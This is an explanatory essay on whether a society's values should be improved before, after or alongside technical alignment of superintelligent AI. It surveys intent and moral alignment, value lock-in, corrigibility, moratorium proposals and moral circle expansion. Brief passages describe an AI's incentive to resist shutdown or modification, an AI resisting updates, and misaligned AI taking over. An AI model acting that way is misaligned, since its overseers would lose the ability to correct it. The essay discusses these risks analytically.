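# Aligning a population's values before or alongside aligning a superintelligent AI

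## What aligning a population's values means, and the possible orders

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Most of that work concerns the systems themselves, but a separate problem is that the goals people would give a powerful AI may be bad, disputed, or never thought through. This problem grows with the system's power and would be greatest with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. People who agree about the danger disagree about whether to work on a society's values before such a system exists, after it exists, or while engineers are still learning to control it.

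Suppose that a slaveholding society of 1800 had owned a superintelligent AI that obeyed it perfectly. If the planters asked for a bigger cotton harvest, the AI would force the slaves to produce it, and if they asked for an end to escapes, it would prevent them. An engineer checking the AI against its orders would find no fault. Now suppose that half of the citizens had become abolitionists. Half would want the plantations running and half would want them closed, so perfect obedience to the society would no longer determine what the AI did, and the outcome would depend on who controlled it.

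Gabriel and Ghazavi ask in a footnote to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) what designers should do when society as a whole is in error, and whether a whole society can find its blind spots before it builds them into AI. They don't answer, but point to the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who thinks that certain institutions and social practices lower the risk of systematic moral error.

### Technical, intent and moral alignment

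Technical alignment is the research and engineering that would make an AI system reliably pursue the goals it is meant to have. The goal is often intent alignment, which means that the AI tries to do what its operator intends, whatever that is. An AI that books a flight to the wrong Birmingham because it misread a message is still intent-aligned, since it was trying to book the flight its operator wanted. Moral alignment means that an AI pursues what it ought to pursue, as judged by everyone it affects. The AI of 1800 is intent-aligned but not morally aligned, because the people it affects include the slaves.

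Gabriel and Ghazavi list three answers to the question of what an AI should align with: instructions, intentions and preferences. An AI that follows instructions literally may give users what they asked for but not what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. Some researchers therefore aim at what the user meant, and others at preferences that the AI infers from behaviour. Instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a survey of work on AI agents, places a fourth level above these, value alignment, at which the AI must tell right from wrong.

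*Safe AI and moral AI* treats safety as conceptually independent of moral alignment. It counts an AI as safe if its behaviour does not unduly harm or endanger humans "and, perhaps, other sentient beings". The "perhaps" matters because whether the AI of 1800, or one that runs factory farms, is safe depends on whose harm counts.

Consequences alone also can't determine whether a system was aligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives the example of an AI that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The AI did well by the intentions and knowledge of 2000, but if Transformers later severely harmed society, a test based on eventual results would relabel the AI as misaligned. The paper's alternative is to judge an AI against a target stated in advance, which raises three problems: deciding what the target should be, finding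 out what people actually want and what actions will cause, and coping with a target that changes over time.

The first of these problems is often called normative alignment. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, cites a warning from the scholar Sutrop that developers may assume a normative solution will follow once the technology is capable enough, even though society has not decided on its priorities.

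### How technical papers treat "values"

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, surveyed how technical research handles value alignment. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite any of four highly cited papers on training AI with human feedback, sorted them by citations and kept 94 that treat value alignment as a central concern. Two annotators scored each paper on thirteen questions. The table gives the main results, with the annotators' raw agreement on each question and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect).

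| What the paper does | Share of the 94 papers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves "values" undefined and undescribed | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Names no specific group whose values to follow | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

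The usual training procedure uses preferences to stand for values. A model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person, or increasingly another model, picks the better one. Researchers fit a reward function to many such picks, then adjust the model until it scores highly. This is utility maximisation, in that a single number represents what people want and training pushes it up. The resulting "values" are whatever the raters' picks revealed, and only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters, usually fewer than 100. *Justice After Identity* (2026) says that a system trained to maximise raters' approval is aligned with that procedure, "not necessarily with justice".

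All four starting papers belong to the human-feedback tradition, so a sample of papers that cite them was likely to feature preferences and reward functions heavily. Smart and colleagues themselves find the 87% unsurprising. They put average agreement between annotators at around 85%, but their published figures for individual questions average about 70%. The higher number may include agreement reached after discussion. The results on preferences and measurability look fairly solid, but we can learn very little from the result on unchanging values, because annotators agreed half the time on that question.

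A paper that aims only at intent alignment can also leave out the definition, because a team that wants an AI to follow any operator's wishes does not need a theory of which wishes are good. The review's findings are therefore consistent with a field that has overlooked the question or one that has left it to others. Smart and colleagues worry about the outcome in both cases, because each postponement gives present habits of design and evaluation more time to become difficult to change.

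### Agreement, better values, better reflection

Population-level value alignment is deliberate work to make a society's values more widely shared, better, or better thought through. A society can achieve any one of these aims without the other two.

- **Agreement alone.** Everyone in a town shuns the children of unmarried parents. It is the custom, and nobody has ever asked why.
- **Better values alone.** A film about factory farms turns 55% of a country's voters against them within a month. The country's moral circle, the set of beings whose interests it counts, has grown. But the other 45% are furious, and few on either side have reasoned about it.
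- **Better reflection alone.** Classical Athens argued over its laws in open assembly and produced philosophy that people still read. Its citizens kept slaves throughout, and they were divided enough that oligarchs overthrew the democracy in 411 BC.

There is some evidence that people can widely agree on values that are not good. The Moral Machine experiment asked millions of people what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. Gabriel and Ghazavi report that the results were noisy but showed a few clear tendencies, such as saving more lives over fewer, and that people in poorer countries tended to give more weight to people of high status. That last view is widely endorsed but hard to justify, and an AI built to follow the poll would also favor people of high status.

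Aiming for "better" values assumes that a society can be morally wrong. Gabriel and Ghazavi note that some theories of ethics deny this. Someone who holds such a theory can still want agreement or reflection, but has no reason to pursue better values as stated.

The aims also call for different work. Moral advocacy, or values spreading, tries to change what people value, and a campaign can succeed at that by methods that leave people thinking less clearly. Work on reflection tries to improve institutions and habits of deliberation. 80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* defends this work by arguing that better collective decision-making probably raises the odds of sane ethical decisions later, whatever those turn out to be. Two proposals extend this idea. A long reflection would be a safe period in which humanity works out its values before making irreversible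 choices. Viatopia, a term the philosopher William MacAskill introduced in an essay for the research organisation Forethought, is an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, even if its members do not yet know what that future looks like.

### Lock-in, corrigibility and timelines

Three more terms explain why the order of work matters at all.

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values controls the future and is very hard to change. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adopts a more exact definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, lock-in has occurred when powerful actors who might once have ended up with many different values all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. For example, if the planters of 1800 had been able to use an AI to enforce their constitution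 indefinitely, abolition might never have come.

A corrigible AI accepts correction and redirection by the people responsible for it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term for a system that cooperates with what its creators see as a corrective intervention, even though a rational agent normally has an incentive to resist shutdown or modification. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives three reasons why developers might need to intervene: they specified the goal badly, the AI generalised wrongly from its training, or their own preferences changed. Its example of the third is an AI that works exactly as intended and helps moral philosophers make progress, which leads its developers to change their views. If the AI then resisted updates, it would keep acting on the views they had given up.

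Timelines are estimates of when transformative AI or superintelligence will arrive. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress. Timelines are best given as probability distributions ("10% by 2028, 50% by 2035") rather than single dates. The corresponding term for a piece of work is lead time, which is how long the work takes to have an effect after it starts.

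### Four possible orders

In a **values-first** order, society settles or improves its values before anyone builds superintelligence. The strictest version comes from people who want a moratorium on powerful AI until moral philosophy has caught up, because they think intent alignment without a worthy intent is dangerous. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* claims that the existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches or exceeds humans across different domains) is higher if researchers solve intent alignment before they solve alignment with democratically determined values. Meeting that condition takes less than moral progress, since a society must have a way to determine its values but need not improve them. Moral advocates, who hold a related view, want better values in place when powerful AI arrives, but they need not ask anyone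 to wait.

**AI first.** In this order, engineers make AI safe and correctable before the large questions about values are settled. Leaving a problem unsolved now so that aligned AI can help solve it later is called deferral. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in 2023, in a passage that Smart and colleagues quote, that "we do not need to solve hard philosophical questions of human values" before aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid egregious catastrophe. Avoiding egregious catastrophe is a much lower bar than achieving a good future. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reasons similarly in the document that sets out the character it wants Claude to have. It wants humans to keep enough oversight to correct mistakes during the present period, and thinks AI can then help civilisation become wiser and more compassionate. Anthropic also concedes that a fully corrigible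 AI is only as good as the people at the top of its chain of command, which is the same problem as in the example of the planters.

**Both together.** On this view, neither task can be finished without the other. If the target of alignment keeps changing, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues, people can't finish choosing it in advance or leave the choice until the end. Robinson, quoted in the 2025 review, sees no point in choosing principles that an AI could not be made to follow, so the people choosing also need to know what the engineers can do. 80,000 Hours fits this view too, because it recommends both better collective decision-making and attempts to build AIs that reflect on morality themselves.

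**Some proposals do not seek shared values.** Gabriel and Ghazavi doubt that evidence and reason will ever bring everyone to a single moral theory. They would look instead for principles that people with different moralities can all accept as suitable for AI. *Justice After Identity* likewise frames the problem as deciding which values should govern relations among people who disagree. *Position* (2026), written for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, would hold AI to minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let it adapt to differing values only within them. Anthropic leans this way on the distribution of power. It would rather start from a diverse and balanced world than from a more centralised one built on values that appeal to it today. The slaveholding society of 1800 is a hard case for all these approaches. Its laws protected slavery, so requiring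 lawfulness would not have helped. A fair procedure would have had to include the slaves, and including them would already have required better values than the planters had.

### First in time, or first for the next dollar

"Values first" can mean that a population's values should be settled before the AI is aligned, or that the next hour or dollar should be spent on values. These claims are independent, but people often conflate them.

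Which kind of alignment should get more funding is a separate question from which should be finished first. Suppose a good future requires both technical alignment, with probability *a*, and good values in the people who direct the AI, with probability *v*. If the two are independent, the chance of a good future is *a* × *v*. Take *a* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.2 (invented numbers). A grant that raises *a* by 0.01 adds 0.002 to that chance, while a grant that raises *v* by 0.01 adds 0.005. On these figures the money should go to values, unless the same sum would raise *a* by more than two and a half times as much as *v*. The calculation doesn't include timing, so a funder could accept the result and still believe that technical alignment has to be finished first.

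*Why I prioritize moral circle expansion* makes a claim of this second kind. As a way to improve the far future, it tentatively favours work on widening humanity's concern for neglected sentient beings over work on making AI behave as its designers want. The essay against intent alignment as a goal makes a claim about sequence, and so does Anthropic. An argument against one kind of claim may not count against the other. For example, if thousands of engineers already work on alignment, that affects where the next dollar should go, but not whether a society can safely build superintelligence while its values are unsettled.

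The order in which the two projects start can also differ from the order in which they finish. Suppose changing a population's values takes forty years and superintelligence has even odds of arriving within ten. Someone who expects to need a wiser society soon after it arrives has reason to start on values immediately, even if they think technical alignment must be finished first.

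## The case for settling values before building superintelligence

People who want a moratorium on powerful AI until moral philosophy has caught up start from a gap that engineering can't close. In 1739 the philosopher David Hume argued that facts alone never establish what anyone ought to do. Researchers could learn everything there is to know about making an AI pursue a goal and still have no idea which goal to give it. From there the argument takes four steps:

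1. People's goals conflict, and one person can often get what they want only at someone else's expense.
2. The more powerful a technology is, the more damage a mistaken goal does.
3. Nobody knows which goals are the right ones.
4. So nobody should give goals to a powerful AI, which means that nobody should build one until moral philosophy has supplied them.

The policy that follows is an immediate, binding ban in every country, with a long reflection while it lasts.

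### Testing the steps

Societies settle most conflicts over goals without finding out who is right. Two farmers who want the same river water can go to court, and both can keep farming afterwards even if the ruling was unfair to one of them. Supporters of a moratorium reply that this only works while neither side can win outright. If one farmer owned an obedient superintelligence, the court could not enforce a ruling against that farmer. This is a serious worry, but it is about power, and it would arise even if everyone knew how the water should be shared. Dividing power might ease it without any progress in ethics.

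History supports the second step. 80,000 Hours points out that atrocities become more consequential as the society committing them gains power. But the damage also depends on how long an error lasts and how much people ask the AI to do. If people can still correct the AI, the error need not be permanent, though it may last a lifetime for those who suffer it. *De-emphasise alignment, emphasise restraint* recommends a collective effort to keep an AI's goals narrow, partly because its author doubts that people alive today have any right to shape the cosmic future. An AI that designs malaria vaccines has far fewer opportunities to make moral errors than one that plans the settlement of the galaxy. But this restraint is hard to maintain because everyone with access to a powerful AI has a reason to widen its goals.

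Whether the third step is true depends on what "know" means. Nobody has a complete moral theory that other careful people accept, but people know without one that torturing someone for fun is wrong. Evolutionary debunking arguments challenge even this confidence, on the grounds that natural selection gave people their moral beliefs because those beliefs helped their ancestors reproduce, which is no reason to think the beliefs are true. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, find that such arguments cause trouble even for stating the alignment problem.

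The fourth step is the weakest. A doctor who doesn't know the best treatment for a patient may still know that one treatment beats doing nothing. Similarly, we may not know the best goals for an AI but still know that building it with certain goals would be better than not building it. And if AI would have cured diseases, declining to build it harms the people who have them.

Developers could also put values first without a ban by aligning AI with society before aligning it with individual operators. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk* argues that a powerful society-aligned AI could then make operator-aligned AIs less likely or less harmful. But the two projects probably share much of their engineering, because an AI must follow decisions reliably whether they come from a society or an operator.

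### Solved, or handled well enough

The argument for a moratorium depends on the premise that moral questions must be solved before superintelligence is built. If handling them well is enough, the moratorium can end much sooner or may not be necessary.

Dale and Saad favor a parliamentary approach. In a moral parliament, each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how plausible it is, and the delegates bargain. Suppose an AI could replace wild ecosystems with managed parks in which animals suffer less. Delegates who care most about suffering hold 45% of the seats and want to do this everywhere. Those who value wild nature hold 35% and consider it an atrocity, and the remaining 20% are undecided. The delegates would likely agree to a reversible trial on one island. This bargain doesn't require knowing which theory is true, and it avoids an outcome that a large minority finds morally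 abhorrent.

However, someone has to allot the parliament's seats, and only theories that people have already thought of can get one. If slave-owning planters had set up a parliament in 1800, it would have had few abolitionists.

*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), which its author calls highly speculative, proposes a constitution as the target for AI and rejects both a final account of the good and unconditional obedience. The constitution would preserve the people and institutions that moral philosophy needs to keep developing, and guarantee a minimum level of welfare for every existing being that matters morally. This is much less demanding than solving ethics, but it still requires deciding which beings matter.

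So a weaker version of the values-first view still holds. To handle moral uncertainty well, a society must first get a few things roughly right, above all whose interests count, but it can leave many other questions open.

### Errors that nobody notices

The philosopher Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that a society is very likely to get those few things wrong. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, he challenges readers to name one society, other than their own, that did not oppress people for their race, sex or religion, fight needless wars, or routinely torture prisoners. He writes, "I doubt that there is even one; certainly there are not many." Most of those societies thought they were behaving well, so our own confidence is poor evidence that we are an exception.

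Williams's second argument doesn't depend on history. Present practices could turn out to be terrible in many distinct ways, and even if each is improbable, the chance that at least one is real can be high. For illustration, if ten practices each had an independent 10% chance of being a catastrophe, the chance that at least one was a catastrophe would be about 65%.

80,000 Hours suggests several kinds of suffering that people's current values may neglect. Factory farming is the obvious example, but wild animal suffering may be more worrying, because most people say they dislike factory farms but favor wild nature. Future digital minds could also suffer in vast numbers, with hardly anyone regarding it as an ethical question.

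Moral errors are unlikely to have stopped altogether within living memory. Modern societies ended slavery and may criticise themselves more than earlier ones did, but that is only a reason to expect fewer or shorter-lived errors.

Williams's argument also counts against a moratorium, though. By the same induction, a society that banned superintelligence and spent fifty years on philosophy would probably still be doing something terrible without noticing. If it then declared ethics solved, there would be good reason to doubt it. Williams expects moral error to continue, and recommends more moral inquiry and enough flexibility to change course quickly when an error comes to light.

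People might not do what is right even if they know what it is. 80,000 Hours observes that most people who become convinced they should give up meat or donate to effective charities don't do so, and suspects that world leaders would ignore an AI adviser that reached strange moral conclusions.

### Moral character before dangerous powers

An older argument by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu centres on this gap between knowing and doing. They published it in 2008 and expanded it in a 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*. They think human moral psychology evolved for small groups with simple tools and is poorly suited to technology that could end life on Earth. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011) lists artificial intelligence among the means of mass destruction that perhaps millions of people will acquire this century.

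Persson and Savulescu's first premise is that harming is easier than helping. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many at once. Staying alive requires many conditions to hold together, and disrupting just one can be fatal. As science advances, smaller groups can do greater harm, and in a population of billions some people will want to. They think education has improved people too slowly since the time of Confucius and Socrates, so they want research into genetic and other biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In 2008 they added that such enhancement should be compulsory if safe and effective.

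In a hypothetical population of a million people who could each destroy the world, if each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing it, the chance that at least one would is about 63%. Making everyone ten times less likely to do it would cut that to about 10%. Limiting the power to a thousand of them instead, without changing anyone's character, would cut it to about 0.1%.

Far fewer people than that might control superintelligence at first. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect that perhaps one to ten people would control it on the present path. The character of those people would then matter enormously, while everyone else's values would matter mainly through their power to choose or restrain the people in control.

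In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the philosopher John Harris (2010) objects that moral enhancement threatens freedom. He borrows Milton's idea that God made humans able to stand but "free to fall". Harris argues that there is no virtue in doing what you must, so a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would destroy virtue along with vice. Persson and Savulescu reply that enhancement leaves people free whether or not freedom is compatible with determinism. If it is compatible, enhancement only means that people's choices are more often determined by what they think good. If freedom instead requires some choices to be undetermined, that indeterminacy limits what enhancement can do. They add that decent people already find some acts unthinkable, and nobody considers them less free for it.

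The dispute then turned to an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks atrocious ones. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, think it would leave people with extensive freedom, and that sparing the victims justifies the freedom lost. Harris replied in the same year, asking whether anything that takes away the choice to try to be good can count as moral enhancement. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, notes that defenders of the freedom to fall still have to explain why it outweighs the value of people behaving well. That is hard to do when the freedom includes using weapons that could kill everyone. Harris's objection also has little force against schooling or better laws, which he supports.

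Harris's other objections apply more directly to AI. Incompetence can cause a disaster as easily as malice, and improving people's motives won't make them more competent. Nothing can *ensure* safety. And while the world waits for people to become better, some die of causes that faster science might have prevented.

Persson and Savulescu reject this last charge. They have never asked for science to stop, because they see almost no chance of undoing humanity's destructive power and need science to find the enhancements. They also admit that the search may take "quite possibly too much time". Their argument supports spending heavily on moral improvement now, but not a moratorium. The two can be combined. The plan that *@William_MacAskill, I'm curious which (if any) of the following is your position?* attributes to the computer engineer Wei Dai, for example, pairs an AI pause with enhancement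 of human intelligence.

### Setting a better example

Another argument for settling values first is that AI systems learn from human example. The enormous records of what people write and do describe a world in which people praise honesty, but deceit and ruthless competition often succeed. On this view, humanity is like a parent who says one thing and does another, and a powerful AI will copy whatever works. People should therefore reform the incentives first, so that decent behaviour leads to success.

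It is doubtful that a model would simply copy the dishonesty in human records. Those records also include court judgments, sermons and novels in which swindlers end badly, and a system that predicts text has to model prosecutors as well as swindlers. A finished model's behavior also depends heavily on later training, in which developers reward some answers over others. Those rewards affect the model much more directly than the rewards of the wider economy do.

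But the economy influences what developers reward. A company that earns more when its chatbot flatters people has a reason to reward flattery. This suggests a narrower version of the argument, that AI companies' incentives should be fixed first. Scher and colleagues describe these companies as stuck in a collective action problem, because each expects the race to continue even if it drops out.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes an attempt to change those incentives from inside. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over. He writes that the other companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. He gives no figures for this and has an obvious stake in the strategy.

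There is some evidence that whole societies can change their incentives too. Harris credits education, public disapproval and legislation with a dramatic reduction in racism over the last hundred years. Persson and Savulescu suspect that much of the change is a façade, and point to Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. Both views could be right if behaviour improved more than the underlying feelings. Better behaviour alone would still be progress for an AI that learns from behaviour, but waiting a century for it would be a long delay.

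### What would count as finished

A ban that lasts until values are settled needs a test for whether they are settled, and someone to apply it. Existing proposals for a halt have neither, because they mostly set other conditions.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Steve Bannon among the first supporters, and the AI Safety Newsletter later reported more than 50,000 signatures.

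The second condition requires the population's consent, but it doesn't require the population to have good values. Free voters in a slaveholding country could have given strong buy-in to an AI that preserved slavery. Whether that satisfied the statement would depend on whether the slaves counted as part of the public.

The statement doesn't specify how much public buy-in counts as "strong", or which countries have to agree. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a poll of Americans in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. In the same release, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The 5% figure doesn't show that, since people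 can dislike the lack of regulation and still want their country to build it first. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed, describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures, which leaves out public buy-in.

Scher and colleagues describe in much more detail how a halt might end. They suggest requiring that alignment research have a years-long record of solving problems, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. None of these conditions requires anyone to have worked out what is good. An executive council whose first members are the United States and China would make the decision, so in practice two governments would judge whether the world was ready.

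It is hard to see who could certify moral readiness. Engineers can point to predictions that came true, but supporters of rival moral theories have no test whose result they would all accept. Agreement among philosophers would mean little to everyone else, and the public can agree and still be seriously wrong, as Williams's examples show. The best available sign may be that people who started with very different views reach the same one after long, well-informed argument, but that could take generations or never happen. A ban that ends only when moral philosophy is "solved" would therefore probably be permanent, even if that was not the intention.

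### How long a halt could last

Even a halt with modest aims is difficult to sustain. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training an AI with more than 10^24 computing operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. But better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, an AI that needs 10^24 operations today would need fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and could then be trained without monitoring. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban much research on algorithms too, although they call restricting research "normally a bad idea". They also concede that countries outside the agreement or covert projects within it could make it fail.

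Smaller measures are already under way. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which the main purposes given are to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. The passage describes six weeks as very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

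*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much smaller estimate, citing a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Eli Lifland writes for. The model estimates that dangerous capabilities would be delayed by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The delay is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Continuing this practice would delay capabilities more, because the waits add up from model to model.

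| Measure | Estimated time gained | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before each new model does AI research | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| The same wait, set at 60–90 days | About 2 months before the same point | Lifland |
| The United States pauses alone | About 6 months until a Chinese company catches up | Scher and colleagues |
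| The United States and China pause, without global enforcement | Probably a couple of years until the next country catches up | Scher and colleagues |
| Verified global halt | Potentially decades | Scher and colleagues |

Lifland's figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and the estimates for national pauses measure the lead over the next competitor, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, everything above the last row gains at most a couple of years, which may be useful for engineering but is very little time to change a population's values.

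Amodei opposes going further, calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to seek a deal with China, and resume slowly only if the deal failed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

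Extra time also helps people settle their values only if they use it for that purpose. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes, at second hand, a statement in which Anthropic says that a pause by one laboratory would change the front-runner but "would not create the wider deliberative process that is currently missing".

### Halting without agreement

A halt could be worthwhile even if people never agree about values, because some reasons for it don't depend on agreement. Scher and colleagues want one mainly because they expect misaligned AI to take over. They also think leaders would need years to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power, even if alignment turned out to be easy.

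Moral progress doesn't require full agreement. Suppose AI development had been halted from 1800 to 1840. Britain legislated in 1833 to end slavery in most of its empire. Many planters never changed their minds, but an AI built in 1840 to obey British law would have been much better for the people they had enslaved than one built in 1800. The same halt would not have produced a much better AI for people enslaved in the United States, where slavery lasted until 1865.

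The harm from waiting grows each year. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions a father who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal has drawbacks, including new openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think racing to superintelligence carries far more of that risk. They believe that waiting even five years might reduce the danger substantially. After that, leaders would have to keep asking whether another year of waiting was likely to prevent more irreversible mistakes than it caused, given the people who would die in the meantime and the chance that someone was secretly building a superintelligence.

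## The case for spreading better values now

Some people want to start improving society's values now, without asking anyone to stop building AI. They claim that an extra hour or dollar does more good when spent on spreading better values than on technical alignment.

### Rare values are cheap to spread

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, expressed the argument mathematically in 2013. In his example, Bob wants the universe filled with "utilitronium", or matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Bob could work on preventing human extinction, but nearly everyone already wants to prevent it, and most of the survivors would have no interest in utilitronium. He could instead persuade more people to share his goal.

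Let *P* be the chance that humanity survives and settles space, *N* the number of people competing to shape the future, and *U* the number of them who want utilitronium. Suppose each group gets resources in proportion to its size, and Bob values only utilitronium. Then the future is worth *P* × *U*/*N* to Bob. Raising either *P* or *U* by 1% raises that value by 1%, so Bob should work on whichever he can raise by the larger percentage. Tomasik guessed that an organisation with millions of dollars would be lucky to improve the odds of survival by 0.1%, but might increase the number of supporters of a rare value by 1% to 10%. On those guesses, winning converts does ten to a hundred times as much good by Bob's values.

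The advantage shrinks as a value becomes more popular. If utilitronium has 5,000 supporters, 500 converts are a 10% increase, while if it has 50 million, even 50,000 converts add only 0.1%.

The argument doesn't depend on happiness being good. Tomasik points out that it works equally well for someone who wants more souls for Christ, or more cheesecake. People with unusual values, even sadists, could use it to get more of what they want, so it supports spreading *better* values only if there is a separate reason to think the values are better.

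### Widening the moral circle

*Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez, 2021) gives a separate reason for concern about neglected sentient beings, based on two premises: all beings that can have good or bad experiences matter at least somewhat, and humans currently ignore many of them. Neither premise requires utilitarianism. In a poll the paper cites, about 87% of American adults agreed that farmed animals feel pain roughly as humans do. Yet about 99% of those animals live on factory farms, and the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at 5–6% since 1999.

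Jacy Reese Anthis co-founded the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how moral circles grow. In a 2018 essay, he tentatively ranked spreading better values above technical alignment. He compared the two by scale, neglect and tractability, the tests effective altruists usually use to work out how to do the most good.

On scale, Anthis thinks the expected value of the far future is close to zero, because very bad futures are likely enough to offset very good ones. He puts the chance that the moral circle never grows to include all sentient beings at 5–30%, an estimate he calls intuitive. One example is a program that mines asteroids and can suffer, but has no face or voice to attract sympathy. Powerful beings might use such minds as labour, or create and torture them to threaten a rival. If the future is worth about zero on average, making it more likely to happen gains little, while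 improving it could gain a lot. Anthis still gives scale little weight, because he estimates that it favours spreading better values by a factor of about two.

Anthis gives more weight to how neglected the work is. In 2018 his own organisation was the only one he knew of in effective altruism devoted to widening the moral circle for the sake of the far future, while several worked on alignment. But the budgets he cites for 2016 are about $7.5 million for a leading group of farmed-animal charities and their evaluator, and about $6.6 million for all alignment work. So moral circle work was more neglected only if ordinary animal advocacy didn't count, and the figures are now ten years old. His argument from self-interest holds up better. People have selfish reasons to want an AI that obeys its designers, but few selfish reasons to protect a mining program.

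Anthis says the most compelling argument against his own position is that technical alignment research is probably easier than changing what a society cares about. He also admits that the comparison rests mostly on intuition, and lists ways that each side could be biased. For example, people who eat meat have a motive to discount animals, and vegans have friends who would approve of the opposite conclusion.

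Success can also be hard to recognise. Anthis and Paez distinguish the moral circle that people report from the one that their choices imply. In some societies the reported circle seems to be widening, but the implied circle has narrowed because factory farming has grown. This difference could matter for AI, because a system that learned values from surveys would probably treat chickens better than one that learned them from people's purchases.

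A society could also expand its moral circle too far. If it shares limited resources with beings that don't matter morally, those that do get less. Anthis and Paez reply that societies have wrongly excluded groups far more often than they have wrongly included them. That record is good evidence about animals but weaker evidence about software, because history offers no comparable case of a group that could copy itself. If a society gave equal weight to every copy of a program, the copies could outvote its human members within days.

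### A model of the choice

The earlier calculation multiplied *a*, the chance that AI is aligned, by the chance that the people directing it have good values. A more general model replaces the second chance with *q*, the value of the future if AI is aligned, where 1 is the best possible future and 0 is an empty universe. If unaligned futures have value *u*, the expected value of the future is *a* × *q* + (1 − *a*) × *u*, which reduces to *a* × *q* when *u* is 0. Raising *a* by one percentage point adds 0.01 × (*q* − *u*), and raising *q* by the same amount adds 0.01 × *a*. The inputs in this table are invented for illustration.

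| *a* | *q* | *u* | Gain from one point of *a* | Gain from one point of *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.002 | 0.005 |

The first row uses the earlier numbers, and values again rank higher. The order reverses in the second row because good values are of little use if the AI will probably ignore them.

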